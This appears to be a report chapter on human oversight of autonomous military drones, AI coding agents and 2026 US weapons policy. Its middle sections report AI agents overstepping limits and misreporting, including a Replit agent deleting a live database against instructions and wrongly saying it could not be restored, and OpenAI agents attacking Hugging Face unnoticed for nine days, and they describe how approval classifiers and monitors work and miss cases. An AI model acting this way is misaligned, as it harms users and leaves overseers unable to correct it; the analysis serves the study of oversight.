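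Armed forces openly buy and sell Harpy, and nobody disputes how it works. It is much less clear how the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, was used in Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the government had hunted retreating fighters the year before with weapons such as the Kargu-2, which could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not report that the drones had killed anyone while operating by themselves, or explain how it knew which mode they were in, though some newspapers called the episode the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer, STM, said that the drone cannot attack until an operator presses a button.

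The best-documented case in Ukraine is a Russian drone called the V2U. Ukraine's military intelligence published details of it in June 2025, and its first known combat use was in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* reports that a Ukrainian radio specialist counted 30 to 50 flights a day in May.

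*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone and kept using it despite civilian casualties. A year earlier, Bondar had written that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. Ukrainian technicians found that captured V2U drones lacked the parts an operator would need to control them but had a computer powerful enough to recognise targets. The drones also seemed to choose targets independently and to coordinate through visual markings.

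The missing parts are the stronger evidence, because without them the drone cannot receive an order to stop. They do not prove that it chooses its own target, since its crew could load a picture of a particular building before launch. Ukraine also has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as indiscriminate. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025), the Institute for the Study of War was more sceptical, arguing that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify the target. It seems about right to say that the V2U "likely" chooses its own targets.

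Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* reports Ukraine's claim that some of the drones it smuggled towards Russian airbases in June 2025 lost their signal, continued along planned routes and set off their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. People had chosen the airbases beforehand. The founder of another Ukrainian company, X-Drone, told The New York Times that it had trained software to look for a fixed object such as an oil tank and hit it without a pilot. This is the company's own claim, and it concerns an easy target, because oil tanks do not move and rarely look like anything else.

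### Interceptors

The pressure to automate is greatest in air defence. Russia sends waves of Shaheds, long-range explosive drones of Iranian design, against Ukrainian cities. Newer Russian drones are much faster and can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production* (Katola, 2026). About a third of the jet-powered Shaheds evaded interception in October 2026, according to *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026).

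Ukraine counters Russian attack drones with cheap drones that ram them or blow them up. Most of these interceptors have a human pilot, but some now fly much of the way by themselves. According to Varenikova's *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia*, the manufacturer SkyFall claims dozens of AI-assisted hits among thousands of interceptions. SkyFall trained its software on more than 10,000 videos of earlier interceptions. UNIAN's *Дроны начнут сражаться с дронами* describes a demonstration in which the software spotted a dummy Shahed well before the pilot did, and the operator only had to confirm the attack.

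Another interceptor, which Ukraine tested in combat near Kharkiv, automates more of the attack. The operator selects an enemy drone on a screen, and the interceptor then handles navigation, recognition, pursuit and attack. Officials say that this automates 95 per cent of the process, but the percentage is a poor measure of control because the remaining 5 per cent includes the choice of target. TechRadar's *L'Ukraine a déjà testé au combat ses premiers drones* notes that there is no public independent assessment of the system's accuracy, and that decoys, friendly drones and civil aircraft could confuse it.

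Civil aircraft are a smaller problem in Ukraine than elsewhere, because the country closed its airspace to them in February 2022. But Ukrainian crews hunt Shaheds from helicopters and light aircraft, which an interceptor could hit by mistake. The Patriot crews that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 believed that their targets had nobody on board. The case for automation is still stronger against Shaheds than anywhere else in the war, because a Shahed carries no one, a wrongly destroyed friendly drone is a tolerable loss, and a missed Shahed may hit a block of flats.

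The operator's remaining choice, which target to attack, is also under pressure. SkyFall says that it could build 50,000 interceptors a month and that the main shortage is of trained operators. If an operator needed five minutes to fly an interceptor by hand but only ten seconds to select a target, the same person could launch 30 times as many by only selecting targets, and commanders would want them to during a raid. The Fourth Law plans to go further, with sentry drones that would take off by themselves when they detected an attacking drone. The operator would choose where to put them and when to switch them on.

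### What officials promise

Ukrainian officials say that people make the final decision to attack, but they also want drones to have more autonomy. Mykhailo Fedorov, who has since become defence minister, told The New York Times in 2025 that the country had to "develop and buy more autonomous drones". CSIS found that the armed forces wanted to automate everything except the decision to attack, and that human control over that decision might later become higher-level supervision. President Volodymyr Zelensky has warned that drones will soon attack people by themselves, and that terrorists and drug cartels could obtain the technology.

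Russian diplomats have told the UN that people should keep control of autonomous weapons but that each state should decide how. A draft Russian law on AI, published in March 2026, exempts defence. Britain has said since 2022 that weapons that select and attack targets need "context-appropriate human involvement". The United States requires appropriate human judgement and is planning an autonomous warfare command. None of these positions would clearly rule out a drone that searches for its own target.

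### Does jamming leave no alternative?

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, told NPR that if Russia lets machines decide in microseconds and Ukraine waits for people, Ukraine will lose, and then "there's no way for us to argue about the ethics of AI". He sells autonomous drones, but soldiers with no commercial interest in them also report that jamming ruins their attacks. A pilot quoted by The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* said he could never have hit what appeared to be a tank about 20 km away without AI guidance.

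Jamming is a good reason to give a drone a target lock, but a much weaker reason to let it choose the target. If a jammer covers 300 metres and the pilot can lock on from 500, the drone gets through and a person has still chosen the target. A cable or cruise control can often get the drone to where the pilot can see again, though cables limit its range and can snag. The decision is harder when no link works anywhere near the target, and the army must either let the drone choose or give up the attack.

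Azhnyuk's separate argument about speed applies mainly to defence. Six seconds is too short for much human thought. But the Russian drone team in Borysivka stayed in the same warehouses through two failed attacks, so the Ukrainians would have lost little by taking a minute longer to decide.

### Limits set before launch

When a drone cannot maintain a radio link, people can still restrict it in advance. ZIR, a Ukrainian company, is developing software that would let a drone find and attack targets within a specified zone without communication. This limit works only if the drone can determine its position, and the jamming that cuts the radio link often disrupts satellite navigation too. If a drone navigating by camera drifts by 1 per cent of the distance it flies, it will be only 50 metres off after 5 km, but after 200 km it will be 2 km off and may search the wrong village. Matching the camera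 picture to stored satellite maps can correct the drift, but less reliably in fog or over featureless fields. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* would have operators guide the drone to the area first, because an error on a solo flight of 200 km could endanger civilians or friendly troops.

Limiting how long a drone can search reduces the number of things it can mistake for a target. At 25 metres per second, a drone that scans a strip 200 metres wide covers 3 square kilometres in ten minutes and 18 in an hour. If there is one civilian truck per square kilometre, and the software has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking each for a military truck, a drone that meets no real target has a 14 per cent chance of making at least one such mistake in ten minutes and a 60 per cent chance in an hour. Small quadcopters can search only briefly because their batteries run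 down quickly, but drones with wings can fly for longer and need a time limit in their software.

Restricting drones to certain kinds of target may do the most good. ZIR says its software can distinguish infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks. A drone allowed to attack only tanks and rocket launchers will rarely threaten civilians, because they own neither. Allowing it to attack trucks is riskier, and allowing it to attack people is riskier still, because software that recognises a soldier may not recognise that he is wounded or trying to surrender. SkyFall is quietly testing software that recognises people.

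Finally, an army can specify what the drone does when it finds no target or loses its link. Harpy destroys itself if it finds no target, though the falling debris could still cause harm. A drone locked onto a target could likewise be set to break off if it lost its link near a town but continue over open country. That rule would mean fewer hits, and the enemy could exploit it by parking vehicles next to houses and jamming the link there.

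All of these limits are settings in cheap software, some of it built on an open-source autopilot. A commander can widen the zone or add trucks to the list in minutes, and will have good reasons to do so after a month of failed attacks.

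## AI agents in companies, 2025 to 2026

A programmer can widen an AI agent's authority by clicking "don't ask again", which is even faster than a commander changing a drone's target list. Agents that write software are the best-measured case of people moving from approving actions to watching them, because their makers can record every approval, refusal and interruption. Much of the data comes from Anthropic, whose agent Claude Code reads, writes and runs programs on a user's computer. Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. The company sells the product, so its comparisons between people and the software need some caution.

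### Prompts, lists and an automatic mode

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a web page. The agent has to read the code, edit a file, run tests and send the new version to the company's server. With permission prompts, the programmer is in the loop because the agent shows her each edit or command and waits for her approval before going ahead.

A list of pre-approved actions removes some of the prompts. Reading a file changes nothing, so Claude Code doesn't ask about it. Users can also add their own rules. A narrow rule, such as one for a program that tidies code layout, does little harm. But many users approve every command, or every program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same because such a program can do almost anything. By June 2026 about half of active users of the command-line version had added a rule for commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now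 the default in Claude Code* (2026), and the share was growing by about a percentage point a week. A quarter of sessions started with all prompts switched off.

In automatic mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a second AI model approves the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the steps. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, since the user can undo the edits. Most other actions go to the second model, a classifier that sorts them into safe and dangerous. It first judges each action quickly, erring towards blocking, and reasons at length only about those it would block. It receives the user's requests and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. After a block, the agent looks for another way to do the task. If the classifier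 blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

A user in automatic mode is on the loop for almost everything and in the loop only for the few cases that the software refers to them. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Users who had chosen another setting could keep it, but those who never opened the settings went from approving each action to approving hardly any. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, whatever its abilities. The August change is a clear example, because Anthropic changed only the default for a model that could already run with or without prompts.

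### Do people read the prompts?

Anthropic reported in August that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most commands are routine, so this rate alone does not prove carelessness. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A plan describes the work before it starts, in terms the user can judge, while a prompt may show a line of code that the user has already seen many times that day.

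Anthropic also tested whether people paid attention to the prompts. A research firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They refused about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent, and did not get worse as sessions went on.

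The figures also provide an estimate of how much human approval would add to the classifier. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, 6 more than the classifier alone, and let 110 through. A company that required human approval for every action would therefore gain very little extra protection in return for the interruptions.

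The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so a programmer would probably take more care with her employer's database. The planted commands may also have been easy to catch for a classifier built to detect them. Anthropic acknowledged that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses it examined, the company found that the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic says the automatic mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

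Few people seem to check that carefully. The experiment gives companies a strong reason not to ask for approval dozens of times a day, but a weaker reason to stop asking altogether. Users objected to more than a third of plans, so a company could keep people in the loop for the plan and for rare actions that can't be undone, and let software check the routine steps in between.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

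Even before the automatic mode existed, users approved less as they gained experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

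Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves each step rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run must step in when it goes wrong. This interpretation is plausible and describes a move from in the loop to on the loop, but it doesn't establish that the new supervision is as good as the old, because the figures leave out how often users refused a prompt. Not all interruptions are corrections, either. In a sample of 500,000, users were supplying missing information or correcting the agent in 32 per cent of cases, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If these shares are the same for all users, experienced users correct the agent in about 3 turns in 100 and new users in fewer than 2. Some of the difference may also arise because people who dislike the tool stop using it before they reach 750 sessions.

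Watching is easy when a turn is short, and half of all turns last about 45 seconds or less. But the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Mackworth's watchers became less accurate within half an hour, even though watching was their only task. A programmer will probably do something else while her agent works for 45 minutes, so how quickly she responds depends mostly on when she next looks at the screen.

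People are also less involved in harder tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, a person was involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Claude Code partly makes up for this by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. But an agent will not stop to ask if it has misunderstood its task without any sign of uncertainty.

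Most mistakes at this stage were probably repairable. Of nearly a million sampled actions, about 8,000 (0.8 per cent) seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions itself, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from checking its classifications against the underlying records.

### Twice the code, and fewer human reviews

A company may not need to approve an agent's every command if somebody reads the result. Programmers submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague traditionally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied how this check held up at a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

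Researchers studied records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose by a factor of 2.31. AI tools may not account for all of the increase. The researchers compared developers before and after they started using AI, with colleagues in the same months as a control. They preferred a cautious estimate that AI use at April's level multiplied pull requests by 1.46. Even that estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start.

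Review could not keep up:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, people reviewed 89 and left 11 unread. By April 2026 those 100 had become 310, of which people reviewed about 211 and left about 99 unread. Although each reviewer did more reviews than before, the number of pull requests that no colleague had checked grew about ninefold.

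The share of merged changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and developers did not file unusually many repairs soon after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but these measures miss security holes, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. A company that reads less of its code may also take longer to find problems in it. The company studied was an unusually favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so the gain may be larger and the change faster than elsewhere.

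The order to double output set a target for merged changes but none for reviews. Late in the period the company also began to approve some changes automatically, deliberately widening the software's authority, but only after volume had made the old arrangement impractical. He and his colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside targets for output, and decide in advance which changes can be approved without a person.

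Open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect, show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of the earlier rate for changes with traces of AI use and to 46 per cent for other changes. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183 per cent more code over the same period. If reviewers had written the same number of comments as before, the rate would have fallen to about 35 per cent, so much of the decline could come from the increase in code. The share of changes that were reviewed stayed at about 80 per cent where there was no sign of AI, but fell below 30 per cent for accounts that submit changes in bulk. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open source,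 found that 79 per cent of merged pull requests by people working with AI got no review or comment from anyone else.

Companies have a reason to go further, because review becomes the slowest step once AI speeds up the writing of code. Suppose a code change takes four hours to write and one to review. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the total drops from 300 minutes to 84, and review takes up 71 per cent of that, so most of the time a manager could still save is in review. Human review had become the constraint inside Anthropic by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

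### How much of Anthropic's research does Claude lead?

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a measure of how far AI had taken over the work of building AI, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where no AI is involved, to AL5, where AI works without any person. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.

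Claude led less than 1 per cent of the measured work in February and 26 per cent in August. By August, more than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Formally, therefore, a person still approves the result of the work that Claude leads, but is at most on the loop for the individual steps.

To build the index, Anthropic extracted about 15,000 tasks from internal records and chat messages of July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Using a model from the same family to rate Claude's work is an obvious weakness. If 65 per cent of the work were really at AL3 and the rater placed a tenth of those tasks at AL4, the AL4 figure would be 6.5 points too high, a quarter of the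 published total. A steady bias of this size could not explain most of the rise from under 1 to 26 per cent, but a change in what the records contain or how staff describe their work might explain some of it.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, later got unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. Most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was blacked out because Anthropic did not want to help other developers. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. This supports the claim that Claude does a lot of the work, but it doesn't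 confirm the 26 per cent figure, and it concerns the speed of research rather than the quality of supervision.

Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can meet the definition of AL4 by approving work they do not understand. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. They propose an audit in which independent examiners pick a piece of work and the people responsible for it must answer questions about it without help from AI. If nobody on the team can explain the work, the company must pause any release that depends on it until somebody can. No company has tried this, and the examiners would need to be experts whom AI companies would rather employ as researchers. But the audit would test what people know about the work, which approval rates and automation indexes cannot measure.

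### Watching 30,000 agents

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. They made more than a billion decisions that month. If people spent ten seconds on each, it would take 2.8 million hours, a month's work for more than 17,000 full-time staff.

Software therefore does nearly all the monitoring. One monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000 in the month. Another reviews records of finished work and flags around 100,000 a week for further automated checks. About 50 a week reach a person. Staff may read those 50 very carefully, but they depend on the software to pick the right ones.

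Bodkin and colleagues quote Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, as saying that in the next stage AI will start most of the agents and people will "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Monitoring by exception works if the cases flagged as exceptions are the ones that matter and someone hears of them in time.

### Learning too late what an agent did

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had told it to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, as he reported publicly at the time. The agent then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin was able to restore it. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of test and live databases.

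Lemkin believed he was in the loop because he had asked to be. But an instruction works only if the model follows it. The program around the model enforces a permission prompt, holding back the action until a person approves it. Lemkin also couldn't override the deletion, because it was complete before he knew of it. The stored copy saved the data. Backups are often better protection than a supervisor because they still work when somebody notices late, though they don't help if an agent has sent a secret to an outsider.

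In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down programs running in about 2,000 places at once and prepared deletions that would have ended training work on hundreds of processors. Anthropic says the classifier in its automatic mode flagged the commands before they ran.

OpenAI took much longer to find out about its own agents. The dates come from the technical report it published in August 2026:

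| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 to 13 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible, and moves to contain them |

OpenAI discovered the attack nine days after it began and four days after the victim's announcement. An agent that acts once every ten seconds can take almost 78,000 actions in nine days. OpenAI had the authority to switch its agents off throughout, but that authority was of little use until somebody knew there was a reason to use it. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI later paused some training.

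Staff at the trading firm Knight Capital saw within minutes that something was wrong, but a firm whose agents work inside other organisations' systems may first hear of a problem from the people its agents have harmed. It would therefore be useful for companies to publish how long they take to learn what their agents have done. That figure is easier to check than a claim that people supervise the agents.

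### How far does this reach management?

The evidence so far comes mostly from programming. Anthropic found that software work made up nearly half of the actions taken by agents that customers built on Claude in early 2026, and that no other field, including finance, sales and customer service, accounted for more than a few per cent. Programming suits agents because tests quickly show whether a program works and developers can return to old versions. A manager who hires someone or buys a company cannot test the decision as quickly or reverse it as easily.

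Large companies are adopting agents. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27 per cent a year before. The share that reported any effect of AI on operating profit hardly changed, at 37 per cent. Adoption may therefore be shallower than the 40 per cent figure suggests, and a firm can count itself as scaling agents while staff still approve everything the agents do.

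The company in He and colleagues' study shows why productivity gains can lag. Output barely changed when the order came to double it, and reached the target only in the tenth month. The gain in code from before 2022 was small and could have been due to chance, which matters because most established companies have a great deal of old code. Code review changed much sooner. Within months, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did. Slow productivity gains are therefore poor evidence that people have kept their old role.

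Agents have spent money mainly in small trials. In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's office, where it chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. It lost money, partly because it sold goods below cost and gave discounts to staff who asked. Anthropic also found that some of its customers' agents seemed to trade cryptocurrency by themselves, but it could not tell whether the trades were real.

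A spending limit can contain such losses if it covers total spending as well as each purchase. An agent that needs a manager's approval only for purchases above €500 can spend €100,000 in 200 purchases without approval. Brokers must already set limits on their total exposure for the same reason.

Large investment funds own shares in thousands of firms and have long relied on advisory companies to recommend how to vote at shareholder meetings. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm said it would stop using these advisers for American companies and use its own AI system, which analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to its portfolio managers. If each meeting has ten votes, that is more than 30,000 decisions, most of them within a few weeks in spring. The managers remain in the loop, but they did not read every proposal under the old system either.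 The change mostly replaces an outside recommendation with one the bank controls, and it may matter more if many funds adopt similar models and vote the same way.

The law limits how much directors can hand over to AI, but sets no such limit for programmers. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires a director to exercise independent judgement. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, every director must be human, and the board must manage the company or direct those who do. Directors may delegate a great deal, including to people who use AI, but they must inform themselves before they decide.

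In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent in approving the company's sale, even though they were experienced and the price was well above the market price. They had agreed to the sale after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, without reading the agreement. A board that approved a major purchase based on an AI program's summary without checking it would be in a similar position.

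The duty has less force in practice than the case suggests. Delaware has since let companies exempt directors from paying damages for mere carelessness, and many have done so. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on their officers, or on experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. The statute refers to persons, so it might not protect a board that relied directly on software. It probably would protect a board that relied on a finance director who had relied on the same software.

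## Military doctrine and treaty talks in 2026

Courts seldom review how an army chooses its targets, so the limits on military AI depend mostly on policy and treaties. In 2026 the United States set out to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons, and the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty.

### The January memo

On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo on AI strategy for the Pentagon. The memo would require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Human Rights Watch wrote in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that the memo had "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the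 use of force.

Human Rights Watch was probably wrong about the formal position. The requirement is part of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In June, Bloomberg still described it as current policy in the report that NDTV published. President Donald Trump ordered an update of the directive that month. A memo that puts speed first could still weaken the requirement in practice if officials take it as a signal to review new weapons less strictly.

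The new contract terms may matter more. American law does not require a person to approve an autonomous weapon's attacks, and the rule on human judgement is only Pentagon policy. A supplier that agrees to any lawful use therefore agrees to whatever that policy allows, even if the Pentagon later changes it.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic, whose model Claude can rank targets in the Maven system, barred the Pentagon from using its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. It rejected contract changes that would have removed these limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

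On 27 February Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy could sabotage or spy on American systems. He then quickly signed a deal with OpenAI, which accepted any lawful use of its technology.

The part of its contract that OpenAI published bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to the policies in force when it was signed, so a later revision would not loosen this limit. But the Pentagon's 2023 directive already lets a commander activate a weapon that finds its targets by itself, so the clause rules out much less than Anthropic's limit did.

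Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law while it considered the case. Both rulings were preliminary and dealt with how the government may treat a supplier, not whether a fully autonomous weapon would be lawful.

The Pentagon reasonably objects to limits set by suppliers, because a commander cannot plan an operation around a company's veto, and voters can remove a government but not a company's management. Amodei's point about reliability is separate, because a model that misidentifies targets will do so whoever has authorised its use. The Pentagon could rightly reply that testing weapons is its own job, but much would then depend on how well it tests them.

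Suppliers' limits are a weak restraint if the customer can buy from another company. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on a later presidential order.

### A doctrine for AI that initiates actions

In April the US military revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. The document is not classified, but the most recent public version dates from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the new text and reported in June that, in a chapter on the future of targeting, the military describes its present systems as "human in the loop" because a person initiates actions, and expects to move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The military adds that the speed of future wars, and enemies' own progress in AI, may require "completely autonomous systems".

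On Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale, the first of these changes is a move from level 5 or below to level 6 or above. How far it goes depends on whether the people monitoring will have time to stop an action, which is unclear from the published quotations.

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The statement and the doctrine are compatible if the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes the future. They could stay compatible as the human role shrinks, because nobody has defined a critical decision. If commanders counted the order to begin a raid as critical and each attack within it as routine, the official could still say that a human is in the loop for every critical decision, even if people approved only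 one action in a hundred.

The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas". It says the military needs unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Commanders must avoid depending too much on AI output without human oversight, and they remain responsible for the priorities, timing and effects of attacks. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting warns that automation does not replace human thinking.

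These warnings are sensible, but experimental evidence suggests they will have a limited effect. In Skitka's experiment, training about automation bias prevented only some of the errors, and a paragraph in a manual is likely to prevent fewer. The new material on preventing civilian harm may have more effect, though the Pentagon had already cut most of the staff who did that work.

Even with the doctrine in place, a particular weapon still has to go through Directive 3000.09 before it can be built. But software that only recommends targets needs no senior review. An AI system could therefore initiate many of the steps before an attack without that review, such as sending a surveillance drone to look at a building or adding the building to a target list. CSIS wants the next version of the directive to close this gap.

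### Ninety days to rewrite the directive

Trump signed the order for that next version on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. It also ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, and to make sure that no company could disable or alter a system that troops depend on. Agencies are to cancel contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, which suppliers probably took as a warning after the dispute with Anthropic.

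The memorandum contains no standard for human judgement in weapons. The closest requirement is that AI be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor how a system works and what results it produces, and can correct it as needed. A supervisor with a veto would satisfy this. The definition sets no deadline for correction, so on a generous reading, engineers who repair the software after it has attacked the wrong building would also satisfy it.

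The Pentagon must also review the directive every year, whereas a little over ten years passed between the first version and the second. Frequent reviews can keep the rules current as the technology changes, and could just as well tighten them as loosen them. They also make it easier to relax the policy in steps too small to attract much attention.

The Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, and no revised text appears to have become public by early December. Officials may still have been arguing about it, or may have issued it without publishing it, as they did with the targeting doctrine. The 2023 version was the latest that outsiders could use to judge the Pentagon's conduct.

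Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the deadline a week after Trump set it. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) argued mainly from American military interests. He warned that hastily tested weapons could hit American or allied troops, or civilians in a country that hosts American bases, and that the host country might then close the bases or its airspace. An enemy who understood this would have a reason to trick an autonomous weapon into such a mistake. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied this danger, and whether the group developing its autonomous weapons had any staff working on civilian harm.

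Gallego's argument deserves more attention than it usually gets in debates about speed. Supporters of faster adoption compare the risk of a mistake with the risk of being slower than the enemy. Gallego adds that the enemy can cause the mistake. In 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly jets even though nobody was trying to deceive them.

### The Senate's rules and a new command

Congress could turn the Pentagon's policy into law, which officials could not rewrite in 90 days. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that included rules for autonomous weapons. Senior Democrats had written most of the rules, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee broadly supported autonomous weapons and wanted the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them and of military AI.

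The draft would keep the standard of appropriate levels of human judgement but specify more of what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon would also have to record the data and logic it used to select targets. The draft would write the existing senior review into law and require the Pentagon to keep a record of failures and near misses. Such a record might have helped with Patriot, since officials often did not fix failures found in its tests.

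A weapon could meet these rules and still leave its operator almost no time to intervene. The C-RAM gun, for example, has a method for intervention, but the operator has only half a second to use it. It is also unclear whether operators must be able to supervise a weapon throughout an attack. If they must, the rules would forbid a drone that searches for targets after losing its communications link, which would restrict autonomous weapons much more than the committee's general support for them suggests.

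The draft also relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The committee proposed a ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban the use of AI in choosing nuclear targets. The ban would cover only the final decision, as did the statement that Biden and Xi made in 2024.

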